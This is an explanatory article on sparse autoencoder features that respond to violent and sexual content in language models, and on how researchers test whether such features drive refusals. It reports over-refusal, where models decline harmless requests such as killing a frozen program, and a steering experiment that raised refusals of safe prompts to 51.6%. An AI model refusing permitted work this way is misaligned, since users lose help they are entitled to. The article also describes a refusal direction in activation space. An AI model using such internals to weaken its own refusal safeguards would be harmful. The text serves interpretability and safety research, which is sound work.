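# Sparse Autoencoder Features for Violent and Sexual Content, and Their Link to Refusals in Language Models

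## What sparse autoencoder features are and how a model comes to refuse

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many features correspond to things a person can name, such as a landmark, a famous person or a bug in a computer program, and some correspond to violence, abuse or sex. Chat models decline many requests on those subjects. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what neural networks compute by looking inside them, use these features to study how a model gets from a request to a refusal.

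### The residual stream, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, that running list is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something back in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position by itself. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, write one layer roughly like this:

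$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(z), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(z')$$

Here $z$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Layers change the stream only by adding to it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The values at any point are the model's activations. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the stream holds 4,096 numbers per token (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Scope*).

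Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations and fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Each neuron would then respond a little to many concepts.

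In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) checked whether SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model from Anthropic, simply corresponded to individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret.

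### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE describes an activation $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The vector $b$ is a bias, the same for every input. Each $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active on this input. For nearly all features, $f_i(x)$ is zero. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is what the SAE does not reconstruct. The full set of features is called the SAE's dictionary.

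The strengths come from the SAE's first half, the encoder, which computes a score for each feature and replaces negative scores with zero (an operation called ReLU):

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The weights $w_i$, the offsets $c_i$, the directions and the bias all come out of training. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Writing $\hat{x}$ for the rebuilt activation, without the error term, Templeton and colleagues train on a very large number of activations to make this quantity small on average:

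$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The second term includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

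A toy example shows this trade-off. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, each with a direction of length one: physical violence, (1, 0); news reporting, (0, 1); and cooking, (−0.6, −0.8). The bias is (0.2, 0.1). A sentence from a newspaper court report produces the activation (2.3, 0.9). For simplicity, the encoder weights equal the directions, with offsets of −0.3, −0.2 and 0.

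- Violence scores 2.3 − 0.3 = 2.0.
- News reporting scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.
- Cooking scores −1.38 − 0.72 = −2.1, which ReLU turns into 0.

The rebuilt activation is (0.2, 0.1) + 2.0 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1) = (2.2, 0.8), so the error term is (0.1, 0.1) and the squared error is 0.02. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. Dropping the news feature would raise it to 0.85, so keeping the feature is better. With $\lambda$ at 1, dropping it is better, because the loss is 2.72 with the news feature and 2.65 without it. A dictionary trained with this higher $\lambda$ would capture that the text concerns violence but lose the fact that a newspaper is reporting it, which is important to anyone studying harmful content.

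Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, was left in the error term, so the features would miss anything there that bears on refusal.

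Newer SAEs mostly change the rule for which features count as active. The penalty above charges for the size of a feature's strength as well as for its presence, so it tends to pull the strengths down. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest scores. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold, zeroes any score below it, and penalises the number of active features (the $L_0$ norm) instead of their total strength:

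$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer JumpReLU, and note that both rules do more to separate which features are active from how strong they are. The drawback is a sharp cutoff. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, points out that a TopK feature just under the cutoff is set to exactly zero. In the public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, only 16 of 32,768 features are active at each token. A zero on a violence feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has detected no violence.

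McDougall and colleagues call these units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that a model supposedly holds. "Feature" is the more common word, but their concern is fair. A feature is part of the measuring instrument, and finding out whether the model relies on anything like it requires separate experiments.

### Reading a feature and testing it

Researchers usually begin studying a feature by looking at its top-activating examples, the passages in a large text collection that activate it most strongly. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, these were almost all mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded more weakly to other bridges and tourist sights, so top examples alone can make a feature look more specific than it is. They also show only a correlation between the feature and the subject.

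Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so researchers have another language model read each feature's example passages and write a short description, called an automated label. The label depends on those passages, so it can be no better than they are. Like the passages, it is correlational evidence, but it is less direct because it is a model's description of them. Yeo and colleagues chose not to sort their features by label because labels can misdescribe what a feature does.

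The comparison is more precise with a contrast pair, two texts that are as alike as possible except that only one contains the concept. Yeo and colleagues, for example, use two requests that differ in a single word, "bomb" in one and "cake" in the other. A feature active on only one request is responding to something about the word that differs. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can also detect a concept. Neither method shows that the model uses the information.

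Attribution estimates how much each feature affects a model's output. The researcher picks an output, such as the model's score for opening its reply with "I'm sorry", and uses calculus to find how fast that score changes as the activation changes. Suppose that in the toy case the score rises by 0.3 for each unit along the first axis and falls by 0.1 for each unit along the second. The violence feature, at strength 2.0, then gets an attribution of 0.6 towards refusing, and the news feature gets −0.07. These are provisional causal claims, because the calculus describes the effect of very small changes to the activation, and removing a feature entirely is a large change.

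Attribution is a good way to shortlist features, but its results are provisional, to a degree that depends on the case. Li's measurements are discouraging. On one pair of Pythia-70M dictionaries, Li used attributions to predict how zeroing one feature would change the features at the next layer. The median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Much of this error arose because the intervention changed which features TopK selected in 84% of cases. Redoing the selection reduced the error to 0.121, but the corrected method was worse at predicting the model's output on a grammar task. Refusals are an added difficulty because they run over many tokens, while attribution is computed for a single number, and Yeo and colleagues found that attribution across all features often picked out irrelevant ones.

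Ablation tests a feature's effect by experiment instead of estimating it. The researcher sets the feature to zero while the model runs and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. In the toy case, ablating the news feature moves the activation from (2.3, 0.9) to (2.3, 0.2) and leaves the error term unchanged. If the output changes, the feature was contributing to it on that input. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the feature may have no effect or another feature may carry the same information.

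Steering sets the feature to a value the researcher chooses. Raising the violence feature from 2.0 to 4.0 moves the toy activation to (4.3, 0.9), and the researcher then checks whether the model becomes more likely to decline. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found a feature that was active on bugs in program code, but noted that this alone did not show that the feature influenced behaviour. So they forced it to a high value on code that had no bug, and the model produced an error message.

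He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Qwen3-4B towards refusal by amplifying a feature that was active during refusals. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that tests for excessive caution, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 68.5% to 95.0%, and refusals of safe ones rose from 3.2% to 51.6%. Amplifying a randomly chosen feature in the same way produced no such rise. The chosen feature therefore causally affects refusal, but amplifying it did not make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

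Steering also has a weakness that ablation lacks. Experimenters often push a feature well outside its normal range (ten times its maximum, for the Golden Gate Bridge feature), so a change in the model's behavior shows what the feature can do. Removing the feature is a better test of whether it was having that effect in an ordinary conversation.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text but has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it, in several rounds, to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. They train it to imitate example answers, and they also have people or another model compare candidate answers, then train it to make the preferred kind more likely. Yeo and colleagues say refusal first appeared as a side effect of this second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

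Refusal training changes what the model writes but doesn't specify how the network produces it. A model could refuse because it detects that someone might get hurt, or because the request contains words that often appeared in refused requests. Models sometimes decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. This is called over-refusal, and it gives some reason to suspect that models are responding to the words.

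Researchers mostly count refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This catches formulaic refusals well enough, but a reply without these phrases may still be evasive or incoherent. Yeo and colleagues found that the absence of a match is not a reliable sign that the model complied.

To find where refusal sits in the activations, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a very simple recipe. They ran a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream just after each request, averaged each set, and subtracted:

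$$r = \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmless}})$$

The refusal direction is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. With toy averages of (3.0, 1.0) and (0.5, 0.8), it is (2.5, 0.2). Arditi and colleagues found that this direction influences refusal in all 13 open chat models they studied, which had up to 72 billion parameters. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

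Harmful and harmless requests differ both in subject matter and in whether the model is about to decline, so the recipe's subtraction mixes the two differences. The toy court report shows how this can mislead. Its activation of (2.3, 0.9) scores about 2.4 along the refusal direction, closer to the average harmful request (3.1) than to the average harmless one (0.6), so it looks like something to refuse even though it is only a newspaper's account of a crime.

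SAE features offer a way to separate the mixture. A harm feature responds to harmful subject matter, such as violence, abuse or sexual content, whatever the model then does, so it should be active on a crime report, a history lesson and a threat. A refusal feature is tied to declining and is active across many kinds of refused request. Templeton and colleagues linked a harm feature to a refusal in Claude 3 Sonnet. Yeo and colleagues illustrated the general question with a request for bomb-making instructions, asking whether harm features become active on the word "bomb" and then activate the refusal features.

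If harm features cause refusals, the model refuses because it recognises harm, in a sense that experiments can test. Turning up a harm feature should make the refusal features more active and refusal more likely. But a harm feature could also be active on every refused request without contributing to the refusal, if some cruder cue causes it instead. The top-activating examples would look the same in both cases. Only interventions can distinguish them, provided the dictionary contains the right features.

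### The public dictionaries

Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers start from a dictionary published by others. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope in July 2024. It contains hundreds of SAEs for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the company's family of small open models. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, came out the same year and covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. He and colleagues compared public dictionaries and list Llama Scope as having SAEs at every layer, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features.

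Yeo and colleagues used both collections to study refusal in chat models, although the SAEs had been trained on base models, before any safety training. Their checks suggested that the SAEs carry over well to the chat versions. Still, SAEs trained on a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse may be poorly suited to finding refusal features, and later releases have focused more on chat models.

Goodfire published SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B in January 2025 (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million features at selected layers. Each SAE also comes in a second version that McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned on conversations, using replies that the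 Gemma models wrote to prompts from open chat datasets. These fine-tuned versions are probably the most useful part of the release for work on refusal. Gemma Scope 2 is the team's largest set of SAEs, but the team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) that it had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026, with 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Six of the seven are base models. Partly to fill the gap in SAEs for chat models, He and colleagues built their own for the chat versions of Qwen3. When their paper appeared in June, they had promised to release these SAEs but had not yet done so. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features' examples and labels, also lists smaller releases by individual researchers, including SAEs for Olmo 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and, in Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, the 31-billion-parameter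 Gemma 4.

These dictionaries don't share feature numbering or a list of concepts. Each SAE describes one place in one model, so a researcher who finds a violence feature at one layer of Gemma 2 has to look for it again at the next layer and in Gemma 3.

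## Finding the features that respond to violent or sexual content

Researchers looking for harm features first choose a model. They are often limited to the few models with public dictionaries, and studying refusals requires a chat model. They then choose a layer and a dictionary, list candidate features, and filter the list.

### Choosing a layer and a dictionary

Researchers often start near the middle of the network. Templeton and colleagues picked the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract features there. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Safe-SAIL* when they searched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, for features on pornography, politics, violence and terror. When they also traced one request about child exploitation through that model, features in the early layers responded to single words such as "sell", while features from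 the middle onwards responded to ideas such as trafficking.

SAEs also work better at some layers than at others. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs at layers 2 to 4 preserved much less of the model's performance than those at the first two layers, and that results slowly improved again at later layers.

Within a layer, an SAE can take the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output as its input. Templeton and colleagues preferred the residual stream, partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. Weng and colleagues found 1,160 safety-related features at the MLP output and 505 in the residual stream, with the same number of active features per token. But their residual-stream SAE reconstructed its input poorly. Replacing the stream with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 1.09, compared with 0.07 for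 the MLP version. Some gap in loss is expected, since the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, but the difference in feature counts may reflect the quality of the two SAEs as much as their locations.

A larger dictionary can have features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In their largest dictionary, only about 12 million of the 34 million features were active in a large sample, and a concept that appeared about once per 12 million tokens had a roughly even chance of having its own feature. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion active features for the same chance. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

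A dictionary could lack a feature for a rare form of abuse in the same way. The model may still represent that abuse by combining broader features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Larger dictionaries also split broad features into narrower ones. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so a single violence feature in a small dictionary will probably become several in a large one.

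### Picking candidates

The quickest way to find candidate features is to give the model one sentence about the subject and see which are most active on the important word. Templeton and colleagues tried this with "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The five most active features included ones for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, and landmarks in general. A sentence such as "The court heard evidence of an assault" would probably activate features for violence, court proceedings and the word "assault".

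The most active features on a single prompt often respond to punctuation or syntax, so a set of prompts works better. The researcher keeps features that are active on every prompt about the concept and discards any that are also active on prompts without it. For violence, the positive set might contain a court report of an assault, a paragraph of military history and a clinic's leaflet on domestic abuse. The negative set might contain a court report of a tax case, a paragraph on the history of canals and a clinic's leaflet about flu. Both sets involve courts, history and clinics, so the main difference between them is violence. This method would discard a feature specific to domestic abuse, because it wouldn't be active on the military history, so finding narrow features requires narrower sets.

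Once researchers find one good feature, it is worth checking its neighbours, the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to its own. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. Researchers can use the same method to find features related to a known violence feature without writing more violent prompts.

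Ranking features by activation is the right way to start a list of harm features because it finds the ones that respond to a subject, but it is a poor way to find the ones that affect the output. In one factual question that Templeton and colleagues studied, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation changed the answer most. Ranking by attribution found eight of those ten. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but they also used attribution to find features that contributed to refusals.

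### Filtering with contrast pairs

A few prompts can turn up candidate features, but testing thousands of features requires more examples. Weng and colleagues built 10,000 contrast pairs across their four domains. They started with texts that contained a harmful concept and had a language model write a harmless version of each. The instructions named the concept at two levels, such as "terror" and "extremist activities", and told the model to remove it while keeping the meaning, wording and structure as close to the original as possible. For example, in a description of a shooting game, the "terrorist organizations" that seize a military camp became "enemy forces".

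Some twins keep violent details from the original text. The game is called *Terror Attack* in both versions. In another pair, a news report of a deadly attack becomes a report of an altercation with injuries, but the attacker still takes a hostage. A feature for violence in general could reasonably be active on both reports, and the filter would penalise it for that. The method therefore favours features for the specific content that the rewriting removed.

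For each feature and each pair $i$, let $h_i$ be 1 if the feature is active on the harmful text and 0 if it isn't, and let $t_i$ be the same for the twin. With $n$ pairs, Weng and colleagues calculate:

$$\text{delta frequency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i(1-t_i)$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_i h_i + \sum_i t_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{n}$$

Delta frequency is the share of pairs in which the feature is active on the harmful text but not on its twin. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on harmful texts, and recall is the share of harmful texts that activate it.

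Suppose a feature is active on 90 of 200 harmful texts and 10 of their 200 twins. Its precision is 90/100, or 0.90, and its recall is 90/200, or 0.45. Its delta frequency depends on which twins activated it: 80/200, or 0.40, if all 10 belong to pairs whose harmful text also activated the feature, and 90/200, or 0.45, if none do.

Weng and colleagues kept a feature only if its precision was above 0.75 and its recall was above 0.2, and they applied this filter to more than 70 categories of risk. The example feature meets both thresholds easily. The recall threshold is low because a single feature usually covers only part of a subject. For example, a feature for domestic abuse should not be active on texts about war.

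They compared whole dictionaries by counting the features with a delta frequency above 0.25. They chose that cutoff by trial, but there is a good argument for it. A feature that is unrelated to the concept and active at random on a proportion $p$ of all texts has an expected delta frequency of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25.

The finished collection has 1,758 features with automated labels, which the team scored for accuracy, and it excludes the raw harmful texts. It includes 309 features for pornography, from five layers spread through the model. Some of these respond more to adult platforms, web addresses and content ratings than to descriptions of sex.

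### Why a good score can fail on ordinary text

A precision of 0.90 sounds as though nine out of ten activations will be on harmful text. That is true only where half the texts are harmful, as in a set of contrast pairs. In most collections harmful text is much rarer. If a proportion $\pi$ of the texts is harmful, and the feature is active on a proportion $a$ of harmful texts and $b$ of harmless ones, then

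$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + b(1-\pi)}$$

The example feature is active on 45% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones. In a collection of 10,000 texts of which 1% are harmful, it would be active on 45 of the 100 harmful texts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision would be 45/540, or about 8%. Someone reading the texts that activate it would see eleven harmless ones for every harmful one, and might well conclude that it wasn't a harm feature.

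The 5% figure may be too pessimistic because it comes from twins written to resemble harmful texts. A feature that is sometimes active on a toned-down crime report may never be active on a recipe. Checking this requires a large random sample of ordinary text. To reach a precision of 0.75 in this collection, the feature could be active on at most 15 of the 9,900 harmless texts, or about 0.15%. Even if none of the 200 twins had activated it, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Confirming a rate of 0.15% or lower would take about 2,000 harmless texts with no activations.

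Requiring a stronger activation should also help. The formulas count any activation as a 1, however weak. Templeton and colleagues examined some features closely and found that strong activations matched the features' descriptions much better than weak ones. A higher cutoff would also lower recall, so the researcher would need to recalculate both scores.

### How sparsity changes the yield

An SAE's sparsity, meaning how few of its features are active at once, can greatly affect what a search finds. Weng and colleagues trained SAEs with about 20,480 features each on the MLP output at layer 17, varying only k, the number of features active on each token.

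| k | Reconstruction error | Features with delta frequency above 0.25 | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The dictionary that reconstructed activations best had no safety features. People often judge SAEs by reconstruction quality, which here would have led them to choose the worst dictionary for finding such features.

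Weng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the small part of the model's activation space that harmful subjects occupy. When k is 20, very few features can be active on each token, and the features cluster around a few main directions. Raising k to 200 lets them capture more detail. Beyond that, the features spread more evenly across the whole space, and because common subjects take up most of it, fewer features remain for rare ones. At still higher values, individual features begin to contribute to many concepts at once and fail the filter. At k = 2,000, for example, the SAE has almost as many active features as the 2,048 numbers in the activation it rebuilds, so there is little pressure for any feature to specialise.

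They also tested the explanation in a toy model with 20 dimensions and 40 features, in which errors on the "safety" direction counted a tenth as much as other errors. Again, the number of safety-specific features peaked at a lower k than the k that minimized feature overlap. This supports the explanation, though the toy model builds in the assumption that safety concepts matter little to the training loss.

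The count of features with a delta frequency above 0.25 ranks the five dictionaries in the same order as the final yield and needs no labels, so it is a useful, low-effort check before a full search. Some of the agreement is expected, however, because both numbers depend on contrast pairs. The setting of 200 is not a reliable default, because it was the best of only five tested for one size of dictionary at one layer of one model. Nothing between 20 and 200 was tested, so the real peak could be at 100.

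The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B and differing only in their starting weights, shared just 30% of their features. TopK SAEs, the type that Weng and colleagues used, were more sensitive to the starting weights than older ReLU SAEs. If one SAE lacks a harm feature, another trained from different starting weights might have it.

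### What the training data contributes

An SAE learns features that reduce its error on its training data, so it may not learn any for a subject that is rare there. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small model. They trained two SAEs with identical settings and 32,768 features each, using 400 million tokens of data for each one. One used the Pile, a large collection of mainly web and other written text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, which contains chatbot conversations.

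The chat SAE, trained on conversations, represented the refusal direction far better than the Pile SAE. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to approximate the direction better than one feature from the chat SAE did. Of the three chat SAE features that contributed most, two were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and one of those often involved sexual content. The third was active at the end of harmless requests. The top features of the Pile SAE had no clear connection with refusal.

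In the Pile SAE, the feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm, and was often active on words like "bomb" wherever they occurred. Kissane and colleagues suggest that this is because web text contains plenty of harmful subject matter but few harmful requests. If they are right, a dictionary trained on web text may be good enough for finding harm features but lack the features needed to connect them to refusals. They describe their inspection of the features as shallow, and they trained only one SAE on each dataset, so differences between random seeds could account for some of the result.

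Kissane and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues, who added synthetic text about bioweapons to an SAE's training data and reported that it learned more features on the subject. Weng and colleagues trained their SAEs on questions and answers about the four domains they studied, which probably helps explain why about 6% of the features in their best dictionary were related to safety. A general-purpose dictionary is likely to have a much smaller share.

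An SAE's training data can also be too narrow. In the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one commenter guesses that an SAE trained only on examples of refusal would split the few available concepts into inconveniently many tiny variants. Nobody in the exchange had tested this.

### Using a base-model dictionary on a chat model

The base and chat versions of a model often have similar activations. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an earlier post from Kissane's team, found that base-model SAEs worked almost as well as chat-model SAEs on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The base-model SAEs failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, and on a small number of unusually large activations, such as those at the very start of a text.

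An SAE's training data may matter more than the model it is trained on. In the refusal study, an SAE trained on the base model with chat data represented the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The chat-model SAEs from He and colleagues therefore call for some caution, because they were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that presumably contains little sexual content and few refused requests.

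In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. When they moved SAEs from base models processing ordinary text to chat models processing conversations, the share of unexplained variance rose by 7 to 8 percentage points. The increase was much smaller for the Qwen models, which the team attributes to the amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

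Their explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. In Gemma 2 2B, they looked for features more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model, using the same base-model dictionary. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both lists. A combination of the 64 features from the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for those from the base model. Adding the chat-model combination to the model's activations on harmless requests made it refuse about half the time, while adding the base-model combination almost never made it refuse.

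So a base-model dictionary can be used for a chat model if the researcher chooses features by running the prompts through the chat model. But those 64 features rebuild the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51, which means they miss about three quarters of its squared length.

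## Deciding what a harm feature represents

A feature that passes the contrast-pair filter is active more often on harmful texts than on their harmless counterparts, but it could represent several things. For example, a feature that is active on descriptions of sexual violence might respond to a particular word, the topic, a writer's harmful intention, a distressed tone or disapproval. Each interpretation predicts different activations on texts the filter didn't include, so the researcher can write such texts and check which ones activate the feature.

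Templeton and colleagues worked out what their feature for bugs in program code represents by checking which inputs activated it. They noticed it on a misspelled variable name in a short Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, two other programming languages, which ruled out a Python-specific feature. The same misspelling in an English sentence did not activate it, so it doesn't represent misspellings in general. Code that divided by zero did activate it, which showed that it isn't limited to misspellings in code. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors, but added that they had not shown that it covers all of them.

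### Testing a feature on six kinds of text

Suppose a feature's automated label is "sexual violence". A test set could start with six texts, none of which needs graphic detail:

- A news report of a sentencing, in which the judge condemns the offender.
- A medical text that advises doctors, in neutral language, on caring for patients after an assault.
- A helpline page that tells survivors how to get in touch and that they are not to blame.
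- A page of a novel in which a woman struggles to tell her sister what happened to her.
- A statute that defines the offence and sets the penalty.
- A harmful request, one sentence long, in which a user asks a chatbot for help with committing an assault.

| If the feature represents | It should be active on | It should also be active on |
|---|---|---|
| The word "assault" | Whichever of the six contain the word | An article about climbers' assault on a summit |
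| The topic of sexual violence | All six | A charity's annual report on sexual violence |
| A harmful intention | The request | A request for help with defrauding a pensioner |
| A distressed tone | The novel, and perhaps the helpline page | A letter about a bereavement |
| Disapproval | The news report, and perhaps the statute | A judge's condemnation of a fraudster |

The last column lists extra texts because most activation patterns across the six texts have more than one explanation. A feature that is active only on the request might respond to harmful intentions, respond to requests in general, or be a refusal feature. Testing it on a harmless request would show whether it responds to requests in general, but ruling out a refusal feature takes other experiments.

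As in the search for candidates, each text also needs a matching text on another subject, such as one about a burglary sentencing. Otherwise, a feature for legal language that is active on the news report and the statute could be mistaken for one that covers part of the subject of sexual violence.

One text of each kind is too few. Even if a feature does not activate on any of 20 medical texts, its true activation rate on such texts could still be about 14%. The texts should also be about the same length, since a longer text gives a feature more tokens to activate on. Recording where in the text the feature activates can help distinguish topic from intention. A topic feature should be active around the words that describe the subject, while an intention feature may stay inactive until the request is nearly complete.

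Translating a text is a good way to test whether a feature responds only to a particular word. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, so it can't depend on the English words. A feature that is weak or absent on a translation is less informative, because the model may not understand the concept in that language. When Weng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a Hindi request about child sexual abuse, the features for sexual exploitation were weak or absent, which they attribute to the model's poor understanding of those concepts in Hindi.

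### Why the strongest examples mislead

If a feature is active on 10,000 passages, its top 20 examples are the 0.2% that activate it most strongly. For the hatred and slur features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the top examples were often racist rants, but at least some of the weaker activations were on more subtle discrimination. Someone who had read only the top examples would probably have labelled such a feature "racist abuse" and missed the subtler discrimination.

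To see the whole range, Templeton and colleagues divided the span between zero and each feature's maximum into equal bands and took random examples from each band. For four features with straightforward meanings, they then had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from Anthropic, rate about 1,000 activations each on a four-point scale:

- 0: the description has nothing to do with the text.
- 1: the description is only vaguely related, or applies to a distant part of the text.
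- 2: the description is loosely related to the words that activated the feature, or fits the text near them.
- 3: the description cleanly identifies the activating words.

The ratings fell as activations weakened, for several possible reasons. A feature's strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated two features badly. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strengths, and this possibility matters most here. If the "sexual violence" feature is weakly active on burglary reports, the label probably needs changing, whereas weak activity on advice about consent fits a response to a related idea.

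Templeton and colleagues doubt that very weak activations mean much, and point out that the strongest ones influence the model most. It is therefore reasonable to concentrate on strong activations when explaining a particular refusal. When the feature is used as a detector, weak activations matter too, because they are usually far more numerous and would produce most of the false alarms.

Samples of a feature's activations, strong or weak, can't show the texts on which it should have been active but wasn't. The team found these misses harder to measure because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. The six kinds of text are a small attempt to measure them.

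How a feature is interpreted also depends on the collection of texts its examples come from. The examples for Claude 3 Sonnet came from the Pile and Common Crawl, a collection of web text, and included none of the conversations used to fine-tune Claude, so a feature for harmful requests might have appeared only in forum posts. Weng and colleagues used a collection in which 25% of the texts were risky. This makes examples of harm easy to find, but it could also make a feature that responds equally to adult and ordinary video sites look like a feature for adult sites.

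### How researchers score automated labels

Researchers usually test a label by giving a second language model only the label and a text, and having it predict where in the text the feature will be active. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

Weng and colleagues split each text into eight segments and asked only whether the feature would be active on each one. This required about 55% less generated text than predicting the feature's activation on every token, and the scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.8.

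Suppose that a text has eight segments and the feature is active on two, both about sexual violence. The label "sexual violence" leads to predictions of activity on exactly those two and scores 1. The label "violence" also leads to predictions of activity on two segments about a street fight, and scores 0.58. The test therefore penalises a label that is too broad, but only if the texts include something like the street fight. If every text about sexual violence in the scoring set is a news report, the labels "sexual violence" and "news reports of sexual violence" will get the same score.

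The choice of labelling model makes a large difference. Weng and colleagues compared three on features from five layers, and treated labels that scored above 0.2 as ones a person could interpret:

| Labelling model | Average correlation | Labels above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43% |

They consider these scores in line with earlier work, but the scores are low. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activations. All three models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

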